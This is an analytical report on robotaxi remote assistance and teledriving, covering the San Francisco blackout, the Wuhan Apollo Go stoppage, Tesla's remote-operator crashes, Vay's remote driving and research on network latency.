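Between about 3 and 8 p.m., city dispatchers called Waymo's first responder line 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on it, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. Waymo had already had six months' warning that the line could fail when the city needed it. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

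At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's Sam Cooper said of the line, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who had called the hearing, compared the wait of some 50 minutes with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. The Voice of San Francisco also reports two reasons why Waymo took so long to suspend its service. Cooper said the company's rules were to get riders to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips at once, and Waymo found that PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic. Both reasons are understandable, but the delay meant that the company was still sending vehicles through dark junctions while its agents fell further behind.

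Waymo would not tell the supervisors how long its vehicles had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. SFCTA adds that Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, although the company's letter to Markey had already given the number of each.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Frances Wang, 2026) quotes the product director Chinmay Jain as saying that vehicles at dark lights in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also told the hearing that it had given the line's staff more training and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

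### The arithmetic of a control room

How busy a control room is depends on how many requests arrive, how long each one takes and how many agents are on duty:

load = requests per minute × minutes per request ÷ number of agents

At a load of 0.5, the agents are busy half the time. Above 1, requests arrive faster than the agents can clear them, and the queue keeps growing for as long as this continues.

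In this illustrative example, only the numbers of agents (70) and vehicles (3,000) come from Waymo. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each vehicle sends one request an hour, which adds up to 50 a minute, or 36% of capacity. If a blackout then hits an area with 1,000 vehicles and each sends a confirmation request every five minutes, those vehicles alone send 200 requests a minute. That is 143% of capacity, so the queue grows by 60 requests a minute.

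In a real fleet the queue has a limit, because a vehicle waiting for an answer does not send another request. Suppose each vehicle drives for five minutes after an answer before it sends its next request. Once 300 of the 1,000 vehicles are standing still, the other 700 send 140 requests a minute, which is as many as the agents can clear. Agents are handling 70 of the stationary vehicles, and the other 230 wait in the queue for about 1.6 minutes each.

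The wait gets much longer if the requests become harder. If an agent needs a minute for each one instead of 30 seconds, the queue settles only when 650 vehicles are standing still, and the wait rises to more than eight minutes, five times as long as before. This could easily happen in a blackout, since a junction full of confused drivers takes longer to assess than an empty one. The stationary vehicles also block others, which may then send requests too.

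A company that staffs for average demand would find no warning of this in its own records. When vehicles run into difficulties independently, some need help while others don't, so total demand stays fairly steady. With an average of 50 requests a minute, most minutes would bring between 40 and 60, and 140 would practically never come up by chance. A manager who looked at months of such figures might conclude that 70 agents were too many. In a blackout the requests are not independent, because every vehicle in the area meets the same dark signals. A larger fleet smooths out ordinary variation even better, but it doesn't help in a blackout, because twice as many affected vehicles send twice as many requests.

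The real evening is harder to explain than the example. Even if every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, 70 agents could have finished them all in 50 minutes. The crossings presumably took place over many hours, and Waymo says that only some of them led to a request, so 70 agents should have coped. Perhaps the checks took far longer than usual, or vehicles caught in the traffic sent many requests of other kinds. Or far fewer than 70 agents may have been free and certified to answer, because the pool serves every city.

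In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises another possibility, that Waymo had a poor system for sorting requests and assigning them to agents. He writes that such systems are often poor in this industry and can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, agents need to clear the front vehicle first because the ones behind it can't move until it does. Koopman likewise saw an "operational management failure" in how Waymo handled the surge, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Waymo has not published the number of requests per minute or the waiting times, which would show whether they are right.

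### The stoppage in Wuhan

Three months later, a fleet stopped in Wuhan, in central China. In *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, Gioino (2026) says the San Francisco blackout is probably the closest American parallel, though the two may have had quite different causes.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. The police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed in the cars for nearly two hours. The police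 knew of no injuries. Zhen Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos in which other vehicles had run into stationary cars from behind.

Some passengers reached support staff much more easily than others. One waited ten minutes for help, though the screen had shown a five-minute wait, then pressed the emergency button and reached an employee within seconds. The employee blamed a network fault and let the passenger get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another pressed the button several times, was cut off each time, and called the customer line more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

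Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. In late April the Chinese government stopped issuing permits for new driverless vehicles nationwide. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that companies could not add vehicles to their fleets. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that local governments had to tighten their safety reviews. The pause therefore also affected Pony.ai and WeRide, whose vehicles had not stopped. China began granting permits again in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026) reports that the company Momenta received one for tests in Shenzhen. By early August passengers could again order an Apollo Go taxi in three of Wuhan's outer districts.

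The investigation has produced little public information. On the first night, the police made a preliminary judgement that there had been a "system failure". On 2 April, a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their findings. In September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what triggered the failure or what the company had changed since.

The most specific explanation comes from a commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), which says that the vehicles lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that each one then stopped where it was, as its software prescribed. This fits what the employee told the passenger about a network fault. But it is not an official finding, and nobody has shown that remote operators made a mistake or that Baidu had too few of them. The stoppage is evidence that a fleet can fail all at once, but it doesn't so far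 support any conclusion about remote assistance.

If the commentary is right, more staff would not have helped, since no agent could have reached the vehicles. The vehicles' own software would have had to find a better place to stop. According to 数智研究社, a draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed in June, requires an ADS to control the vehicle sensibly with its own equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and forbids it to leave the problem to remote staff. In August the authorities also proposed a road safety law with specific rules for driverless vehicles and their manufacturers. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) connects the proposed law to the Wuhan stoppage.

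### When a stopped vehicle is not a safe one

In both cities the vehicles stopped when in doubt, which engineers usually regard as cautious because a stationary vehicle cannot run into anybody. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, point out that this approach also depends on other people being able to cope with the obstacle, and they collected incidents in which people could not. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin, several driverless vehicles pulled over in severe weather and partly obstructed traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026 another driverless vehicle in Austin blocked an ambulance crew on its way to a mass shooting.

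The collection shows that stopping can do harm, but not how often. Tandon and colleagues took their cases from news reports and official complaints, and they acknowledge that the sample is small. Nobody complains about a vehicle that avoided a crash by stopping, so such cases are missing. One of their examples, the Cruise crash in San Francisco, even supports stopping. They describe it as a sudden stop that made matters worse, but in Koopman's account the dragging began when the vehicle moved off again.

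The danger of a stop depends on where the vehicle stands and for how long. A car at the kerb of a quiet street can wait an hour for an answer, whereas a car on an elevated road in Wuhan was a hazard within seconds. Smith thinks the definition of a minimal risk condition does not separate safe stops from dangerous ones clearly enough, and he has campaigned for four years to add a "floor", a minimum that a stop must meet. He argues that a vehicle that waits for remote assistance in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop, arguably belongs in Level 3, the class of systems that rely on a person to take over. To keep the Level 4 label, a company would then have to ensure that a vehicle could at least get itself out of a junction when nobody answered its request for help.

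The number of stopped vehicles matters as well. Other drivers can usually get round one stopped vehicle, and one crew can fetch it. But when many stop, they have to queue for crews just as they do for agents. If 64 vehicles need retrieval, each retrieval takes an hour and the company has ten crews, the last vehicle will wait more than six hours. (The 64 is the upper estimate for San Francisco, and the other numbers are invented.) Engineers who judge a stop by the risk from a single vehicle will miss this delay.

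### Remedies and what they cost

The cheapest remedy is for the vehicles to send fewer needless requests. In the illustrative blackout, if the 1,000 vehicles each sent a request every 20 minutes instead of every five, 70 agents could easily answer the resulting 50 requests a minute. Waymo says nobody can be certain, without an expert review of each stop, whether the vehicle needed the help it got. Its new regional marking should remove many of the needless requests.

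The drawback is that vehicles no longer get an agent's confirmation at junctions where they would previously have requested it. Waymo can cite the 7,000 signals its vehicles crossed, but it has not said how many of those crossings followed an agent's confirmation, so the number does not show how well the vehicles would do alone. A regional mark also introduces a new risk of errors across the whole fleet. Power may return street by street, and if staff draw the area badly or remove the mark too late, every vehicle there gets the same misleading information.

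Mahmood asked for surge staffing, meaning a much larger workforce that Waymo can call on in an emergency. If all 3,000 vehicles in the example sent a request every five minutes, it would take 300 agents to keep up, while ordinary demand occupies only 25. Paying the other 275 to wait would cancel much of the saving from having no drivers. A company could instead train other employees to answer one simple type of question, such as whether it is safe to cross at a dark signal, and call them in when necessary. They would have to start work quickly, because in San Francisco the service stopped less than an hour after requests surged. They also could not help if the data link had failed.

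Taking vehicles off the road early reduces the load without any extra staff. Waymo could have done this on 20 December, hours before the agents fell behind, and its new alert should help it decide sooner. But people then lose their transport in the middle of an emergency, often because of an outage that would have ended by itself. San Francisco wants companies to settle such decisions in advance, in emergency plans that they expand as the fleet grows and rehearse with the city. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for planning that allows for overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications. Rehearsals also take up firefighters' and dispatchers' time, but they could have revealed the trouble with the telephone line before an ambulance depended on it.

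People on the scene can also take control. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct the vehicle with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the vehicle's outside speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the vehicle remotely, it can release control to a firefighter, who drives it away. This works even when the company's agents are overloaded, as long as someone answers and releases the vehicle. But it takes a firefighter away from the fire, and both the city and Waymo said at the hearing that first responders already move too many vehicles.

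A vehicle that could recognise gestures and spoken orders would save them most of that work. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. Its developers tested it under controlled conditions with a limited set of standard gestures, so smoke or a partly hidden officer could make it far less reliable. Waymo's November recall over police hand signals also suggests that the problem is hard on real streets. The vehicle would also have to determine whether the person signalling has the authority to direct it. Tandon and colleagues want it to estimate its confidence in both the meaning of the signal and the person's authority before it obeys. If its confidence is too low, it will probably have to request remote assistance, which in a blackout means waiting in the queue again.

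## Tesla and Vay: remote staff who drive the vehicle

Tesla and Vay both drive vehicles remotely on public roads. Tesla's remote staff can take control of a robotaxi that is stuck. At Vay, a Berlin company, the remote staff's only job is driving. They bring an empty rental car to a customer, who gets in and drives it. By contrast, as of February 2026, Waymo had used only in training its tool for moving a car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph.

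### Tesla's last resort

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Karen Steakley, a policy director at the company, described its remote staff in a letter of 26 March 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with the other companies' replies. Most of the work resembles Waymo's. An operator can connect to a vehicle only after the ADS or a rider requests help and Tesla's software assigns the request to that operator. The operator can then give advice, change the vehicle's path, restart a system, or "nudge" the vehicle a short distance forwards or backwards.

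If nothing else works, the operator may take direct control. Steakley writes that this is possible only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, that the ADS must grant access, and that the vehicle then goes no faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). In another answer, Steakley gives a stricter rule, that direct control starts only from a standstill. The system also checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts any command. Direct control is meant to move a badly placed vehicle without waiting for a field crew or a firefighter. Something similar could have helped Waymo in the San Francisco blackout, when it had to send people to fetch as many as 64 vehicles.

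In the letter, Tesla mentions encrypted video, audio and vehicle data, and control rooms in Austin and in Palo Alto, California. It does not say whether the operator has a steering wheel, what the cameras cover, which networks carry the video, or what the vehicle does if the connection drops while someone is driving it remotely. Tesla also gave no figure for average or worst-case latency, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

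Motorhead (2026) reports in an investor's newsletter, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, that Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026 and that its driverless vehicles covered nearly 2 million miles (3.2 million km) through September. The change was apparently gradual. In August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, was still cautious about whether the Austin fleet ran without monitors. The service reached Dallas and Houston in April. In about September, Tesla added the Cybercab, which crashed eight times in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*.

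### Vay's rental cars

Vay builds its equipment into cars that authorities have already approved for the road and connects them to a station it designed, according to Vay's *Our teledriving first approach* (2024). The station has a car's steering wheel and pedals. Vay's *How we make remote driving possible* describes monitors that show a 360-degree view from cameras on the outside of the car and a headset that carries street sounds. The driver can talk to customers or the police through a microphone in the car, and sees the route on one screen and a map on another.

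Each car connects to several mobile networks at once, so the driver stays connected if one fails. Vay also lists custom-designed hardware and a fail-safe function as protections. TechRadar's *Teledriving takes off* reports that TÜV Süd, the certification body that also audited Waymo, confirmed at Vay's request that the technology is safe. In December 2024, the cars could go up to 26 mph (42 km/h), according to NVIDIA's *Driving Mobility Forward, Vay Brings Advanced Automotive Solutions to Roads*.

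Vay's service is meant to solve two problems with car sharing, finding a car and finding somewhere to leave it. The EIB, the European Union's investment bank, says that it solves both. Each car needs its own remote driver while it is being delivered or collected, so Vay's staff cannot each cover several moving cars at once, as Waymo's do. Vay saves labour because the customer drives for most of the rental. If delivery and collection took ten minutes each and the customer kept the car for two hours in between, one remote driver could keep seven cars in use, provided the bookings fitted together perfectly.

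Vay's cars were on the road in Las Vegas in September 2026, and *Waymo, Vay, and Zoox in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) includes footage of one. Germany has allowed remotely driven cars under a special ordinance since 2025. Vay also wants to sell remote driving to operators of driverless lorries, for the distribution yards and city streets at either end of a motorway trip (Vay, *Remote Driving for Autonomous trucking*).

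### Five crashes

American companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. Until May 2026, Tesla blacked out each report's description of what happened. The uncensored reports showed that a remote operator was in control in two crashes, and Tesla has since reported three more such crashes.

| Date and place | What the operator was doing | What the vehicle hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
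| July 2025, Austin | Took over when the ADS would not go forward, accelerated, turned left and mounted the kerb | Metal fence | 8 mph (13 km/h) |
| January 2026, Austin | Took over from a standstill to help with navigation and drove straight on | Temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph (14 km/h) |
| May 2026, Houston | Was getting the vehicle out of a dead-end road and onto a grassy slope | Hidden tree stump | 2 mph (3 km/h) |
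| August 2026, Dallas | Moved forward between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph (0.6 km/h) |
| August 2026, Austin | Drove along an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph (1.6 km/h) |

The first and third entries come from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, the second from the federal report reproduced as Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), and the last two from Lambert's *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (2026). The four reports from 2026 record property damage and no injuries.

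According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the vehicles in the first two crashes carried a safety monitor and no passengers. In both cases the monitor had asked for remote help and could see the fence or barricade through the windscreen when the remote operator drove into it. The reports do not explain why the monitor failed to prevent the collision. Perhaps there was too little time, or the monitor assumed that the remote operator had seen the obstacle.

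The form for the January crash lists the ADS as "Verified Engaged" and the type of operator as "None", but according to the narrative, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces with these entries, a teleoperator "took over vehicle control". A count based only on the form's fields would have attributed the crash to the software. Tesla first entered a remote operator in the proper field for the Houston crash, and by October it had done so for three of the five crashes.

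### What five crashes can show

A company files a crash report only when there has been a crash. If a remote operator takes over, backs the vehicle out of a dead end and hands it back, NHTSA receives no report. Electrek finds it notable that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but this would be true however often or rarely takeovers failed.

The failure rate can't be calculated because Tesla keeps the number of takeovers secret. If there were 100, the five crashes would mean that one takeover in 20 ended in a collision, which would be a good reason to take the tool away from the operators. If there were 10,000, the rate would be one in 2,000, which might be better than an employee could manage from the driver's seat.

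Motorhead counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes from July 2025 through September 2026, so the five under remote control make up about 12 per cent. Remote operators would have had to drive about 12 per cent of the fleet's total distance for their crash rate per mile to match the average. If, as Steakley writes, direct control is rare, brief and never faster than 10 mph, they drove far less than that, and Tesla's vehicles have crashed far more often per mile under remote control than otherwise.

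The comparison per mile doesn't show that the operators are worse drivers than the software, because they take over where the software could not proceed. Two of the five crashes happened in gaps barely wider than the vehicle. A fair comparison would put an employee in the driver's seat in the same alley, and nobody has published one. The comparison per mile also counts a scraped dumpster the same as a collision at full speed. It does show that these short stretches are unusually difficult, so a company that relies on remote driving should test it there instead of on ordinary streets.

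The crashes also show the limits of Tesla's safeguards. The speed cap kept the damage small, but the connection check, the health check and the ADS's permission did not prevent collisions with objects as large as a fence, a barricade and a parked car. Neither did automatic braking, if the vehicle has any that works under remote control.

Motorhead contrasts Tesla with Waymo and Zoox, whose more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021 include none with a remote operator driving, because their remote staff do not drive. The drawback is that a vehicle can block a street until a crew arrives.

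### How delay lengthens a stop

A remote driver sees the road late, because the picture takes time to reach the screen, and the car obeys late, because the command takes time to travel back. For stopping, the sum of the two delays is what counts. The distance a car needs is

stopping distance = speed × (delay + reaction time) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

with speed in metres per second. The table uses a total delay of 0.3 seconds, a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 m/s². That is a hard stop, close to the emergency values of 6 and 6.5 m/s² that Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, cite from earlier work. The delay is an assumption and not a measurement of either company's system. The distances are in metres, each rounded separately.

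| Speed | Reaction | Braking | Total, driver in the car | Added by delay | Total, remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (Tesla's cap) | 4.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| 26 mph (Vay's limit in 2024) | 11.6 | 11.3 | 22.9 | 3.5 | 26.4 |
| 50 km/h (31 mph) | 13.9 | 16.1 | 30.0 | 4.2 | 34.1 |

If a child steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and a driver in the car could just stop in time, a remotely driven car would need four more metres. It would reach the child at about 25 km/h, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres.

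A remote driver can make up for a steady delay by slowing down slightly, though. At 46 km/h instead of 50, the car again stops in 30 metres. At 26 mph (42 km/h), a Vay car with this delay needs less room to stop than an ordinary car at 50 km/h. But the delay on mobile networks varies, and a speed low enough to offset a 0.3-second delay is too high for a one-second delay. Delay also makes steering harder, which the formula leaves out.

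Delay probably explains little about Tesla's two faster crashes. At 9 mph, a 0.3-second delay adds 1.2 metres of travel, but an attentive driver would have noticed a construction barricade from much further away. The operator more likely did not see it or misjudged where the vehicle's corner was. At the 0.4 mph of the Dallas crash, the same delay adds only 5 centimetres, but the gap between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV may be no wider than that. A better network would not have shown the Houston operator a stump hidden in the grass, whereas someone in the vehicle could have got out and looked.

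### When the link fails

If the connection fails completely, the remote driver can't see or brake, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 14 metres every second. The simplest remedy is for the car to brake to a stop automatically whenever it loses the signal. Brettin and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig write that remote driving projects often rely on this, and they set out to test whether it is safe for the traffic behind.

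The researchers took drone recordings of a straight city street and picked out about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another. Starting from each moment, they simulated the front vehicle losing its connection and braking at 3.41 m/s², a firm but ordinary rate for a human driver. The driver behind braked equally hard after a fixed reaction time. The cars collided in 8 per cent of the scenes with a reaction time of one second, 27 per cent with 1.5 seconds and 49 per cent with two seconds. In a second model, in which the following driver brakes less abruptly, they collided in 73 per cent of the scenes with a two-second reaction time.

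When two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers while its driver reacts. So the 49 per cent mostly means that the gap was shorter than two seconds in about half of the recorded moments. The simulation measures how closely people follow each other in town, and the same cars would collide if the driver in front braked just as hard to avoid a dog.

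Brettin and colleagues answer that the driver behind may also see a dog, a red light or a bank of fog and prepare for it, whereas nobody outside the car can see a lost connection. That is a fair point, but the size of the danger depends mainly on how often connections fail with somebody close behind, which they did not model. They state that their percentages are shares of scenes, not crash rates. The longer reaction times probably also overstate the risk for an alert driver. The result is good evidence that braking on the spot can cause a crash, but it cannot be used to estimate how many crashes would occur.

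When the front vehicle braked half as hard, collisions with the car behind fell from 49 to 19 per cent if the driver behind took two seconds to react. But the front vehicle then needs 56 metres instead of 28 to stop from 50 km/h, with nobody watching the road. Ordinary driver assistance cannot take over during the stop. Automatic emergency braking is designed to soften an imminent collision, and lane-keeping needs supervision from a driver, but the remote driver has just been disconnected.

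Researchers in Munich have proposed a partial solution, the "free corridor". The remote driver's screen shows the path the car would take if it lost the signal, and the driver has to keep that path clear at all times. This protects anything ahead that stays still, but somebody could step into the corridor after the picture freezes. On a street full of parked cars, the driver may be unable to keep a long corridor clear, and a short one requires the car to brake hard, which again risks a collision from behind.

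Using several networks makes a lost connection less likely, but it works best against faults that affect only one network. A large power cut or a crowded event can affect all of them. If a company drove its whole fleet remotely, every moving car would then stop at the same time. Something similar happened in Wuhan, because of lost contact with Baidu's cloud, according to one commentary.

Tesla's speed cap helps more with this problem than with any other. At 10 mph, a vehicle braking at 6 m/s² stops within 1.7 metres of losing the signal, and one braking very gently needs only about 6 metres. Either way, it stops close to where it was already stuck. The way Vay's cars stop matters much more, because they move with the traffic.

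### Where a remote driver should be allowed to go

In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) propose allowing remote operation in a place if, and only if, the vehicle could bring itself to a minimal risk condition there without any connection. Companies usually decide where to allow remote driving by measuring the network and excluding streets with a weak signal. Brettin and colleagues think this is the wrong test, because no measurement can guarantee the signal on the day.

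Their main example is a robotaxi that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who guides it between the barriers. Halfway through, the connection fails. Nobody can predict how well the ADS, the obvious backup, would stop the vehicle there, because it was not designed for construction sites. The vehicle might brake hard in front of a lorry or roll towards the workers. Brettin, Salem and colleagues call this an undefined state and consider the risk unreasonable. They apply the same rule to remote assistance, since a vehicle that follows an operator's waypoints through the site has the same problem when the waypoints stop.

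They would therefore add a separate system to the vehicle solely to stop it safely, and allow remote operation only in conditions that system can handle. In a second example, the ADS can drive on a motorway only in dry weather. The stopping system also works in rain, so a remote driver may take over when it rains. Neither system works in snow, so nobody may drive the vehicle in snow, remotely or otherwise. With this approach, engineers no longer have to prove the mobile network fit for a safety-critical job, which would be close to impossible because the phone companies own the towers.

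This rule removes much of remote driving's appeal. Developers like to present remote driving as a way to handle everything the software cannot, but under the rule it can be used only where the vehicle already has some competence of its own. Brettin, Salem and colleagues concede that a system able to stop safely with no human backup is a Level 4 system. A company that chose remote driving to avoid building such a system would therefore have to build one anyway. This conclusion is inconvenient for Vay, which employs Ole Hans, one of the four co-authors.

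How inconvenient it is depends on how much easier stopping is than driving. On an open road it should be much easier, because the system has to find one free space and reach it within a few seconds, without working out who goes first at a junction. At a construction site the difference may nearly vanish, because to stop without hitting anybody the system has to recognise cones, barriers and workers, which the ADS could not be trusted to do. Brettin, Salem and colleagues offer a concept with worked examples but no working vehicle, so how much easier stopping would be is still an open question.

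Low speed is an easier way to meet the rule, although Brettin, Salem and colleagues do not develop the idea. A vehicle that travels at 10 mph and stops within two metres needs very little intelligence to stop safely in a car park or a dead-end street. Tesla's speed cap would arguably meet the rule there, but not on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway, where standing still is dangerous. Similarly, a British guide that they cite says that vehicles in normal driving should have enough self-driving ability on board to stop safely when the link fails. It describes a straight-line stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

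### One driver, one connection

The best argument for remote driving is that somebody is clearly in charge. Vay states that a trained remote driver drives each of its vehicles, with full control of the steering, brakes and accelerator. If a Vay driver passed a school bus, the mistake would be the driver's, whereas when a Waymo vehicle did so in Austin, the agent and the software had each relied on the other. Because Vay's driver watches the road all the time, the vehicle doesn't need software to detect when human help is needed. Waymo's software failed to do this when its vehicles drove into closed freeway lanes.

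In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) add a practical argument for remote driving. They consider a driverless lorry that spends most of its trip on the motorway and meets a construction site with missing lane markings. A remote assistant can help only after the lorry has stopped, and can only restore what the software could do before. A remote driver could take over while the lorry was still moving and steer it for several miles. Hans and Walter went through types of road and event one at a time, without trials, and Hans's employer sells remote driving to lorry operators. Their reasoning is still plausible, and it shows what Tesla gives up for safety by letting operators start only from a near standstill. The vehicle has to block the road before an operator can take over.

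It is also much easier to claim that responsibility is clear at Vay than at Tesla. Tesla's ADS requests help, controls whether the remote operator gets access and limits the speed, while the operator steers. When the vehicle hit the barricade in January, Tesla recorded on its form that the ADS was engaged and that there was no operator. If Tesla itself can describe the event in two ways, a court or an injured pedestrian will have trouble identifying a single responsible driver.

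However, a remote driver depends entirely on the connection and the cameras. Hans and Walter themselves expect remote assistance to cope better with a weak network, and warn that remote driving could be confined to "ODD-Islands", or isolated patches of good coverage. If a remote driver's command arrives late, the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime, whereas a vehicle waiting for a remote assistant's answer stays still. The driver also cannot feel a slope or a wheel against a kerb, and cannot see anything the cameras miss, such as the stump in Houston.

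Under a compromise that researchers call shared control, the remote driver steers and software on the vehicle overrides any command that would cause a collision. This would suit Tesla's vehicles, which already have the sensors and software, and a working version should have prevented the contact with the fence and the barricade. It would be less useful in Dallas, where a vehicle wedged between a lorry and a parked SUV may have requested help because its software calculated that the gap was too narrow. If the same software could override the operator, the vehicle would stay there until somebody moved the lorry.

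## Experiments on how well people drive and supervise from a distance

Researchers running an experiment see every attempt, unlike readers of Tesla's crash reports, and can change one thing at a time, such as the delay between turning the steering wheel and seeing the effect on the screen. Delay has attracted much of the attention, partly because engineers often quote 300 milliseconds (ms) as the longest delay a remote driver can cope with.

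### Where the 300 milliseconds come from

Stefan Neumeier and colleagues published the study behind this number in 2019, and *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) describes it in full. Twenty-eight licensed drivers with a median age of about 27 sat at a simulator with three monitors, a steering wheel and pedals. They drove between pylons, along a winding road and into a parking space. The researchers delayed the commands by 0, 150 or 300 ms and the picture by the same amount. The equipment added another 67 ms, so drivers saw the effect of their actions after a total of 67, 367 or 667 ms.

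| Median result | 67 ms | 367 ms | 667 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed between pylons (km/h) | 20.1 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| Average speed on the winding road (km/h) | 38.3 | 34.6 | 31.4 |
| Braking on the winding road (m/s²) | 1.5 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Average speed while parking (km/h) | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Drivers' rating of their workload (points) | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |

Delay impaired driving most between the pylons, where people had to steer constantly. With a delay of 367 ms they drove significantly slower and turned the wheel further, and at 667 ms they also left the lane more often. On the winding road they braked much harder with either delay than without one, although individual drivers differed a lot. Delay did not significantly change any measure of parking, which people did at walking pace.

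From this Neumeier concluded that a round-trip delay below 300 ms is good enough for skilled and trained remote drivers. But Neumeier tested no constant delays between 67 and 367 ms, and does not describe the participants as trained remote drivers. The 300 ms limit is therefore a judgement, supported by a comparison with video games. Neumeier calls the results first tendencies.

The 300 ms figure has also become ambiguous. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) gives the delays in the 2019 study as 0, 150 and 300 ms, and reports that 300 ms clearly made driving worse. These are one-way delays, so an engineer who treats 300 ms as a limit might apply it to the round trip or to each direction, which would allow twice the total delay.

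The 2019 study is also weak evidence on varying delay. The participants drove a fourth course on which the added round-trip delay changed from section to section, ranging from 0 to 500 ms. They wandered across the lane significantly more than on the winding road without delay, but not significantly more than on the winding road with constant delay. However, the fourth course was a different road, and people drove it at 53 km/h, so any effect of the variation is mixed up with the effects of the road and the speed, as Neumeier partly acknowledges.

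This gap matters because the delay varies on real networks. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite test drives in American cities in which the delay on a 4G network averaged 82 ms with a standard deviation of 30 ms, and another American measurement of up to 358 ms. A driver can learn to allow for a constant delay by turning the wheel a little early, but a changing delay also changes how early the driver needs to turn.

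### How drivers respond to longer delays

Delay interferes with steering because the driver cannot immediately see whether a correction has worked. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is pointing two degrees to the left of its lane, so it drifts sideways at almost half a metre a second. The driver turns right, but the screen still shows the car drifting left until the delay has passed, so the driver turns further. The two corrections together swing the car too far to the right, and the driver has to turn back. At 20 km/h the same error produces a drift of only about 20 centimetres a second, which leaves the driver more time to see whether the first correction has worked.

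Delay also impairs software that steers by camera. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 simulated runs in which a lane-keeping program received delayed images. The program kept its lane reliably when the images were less than 150 ms old. Between 150 and 225 ms, the share of completed runs fell sharply, and delaying the steering commands as well made performance worse. People's driving usually deteriorates more gradually, since they can slow down or look further ahead.

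Drivers don't always slow down, though. In *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had 20 people steer a simulated car through a double lane change marked by 30 cones. Each person made five runs at each of seven delays from 0 to 900 ms, 700 runs in all. The researchers measured how far the car strayed from the middle of the course, how long it took and how many cones it hit.

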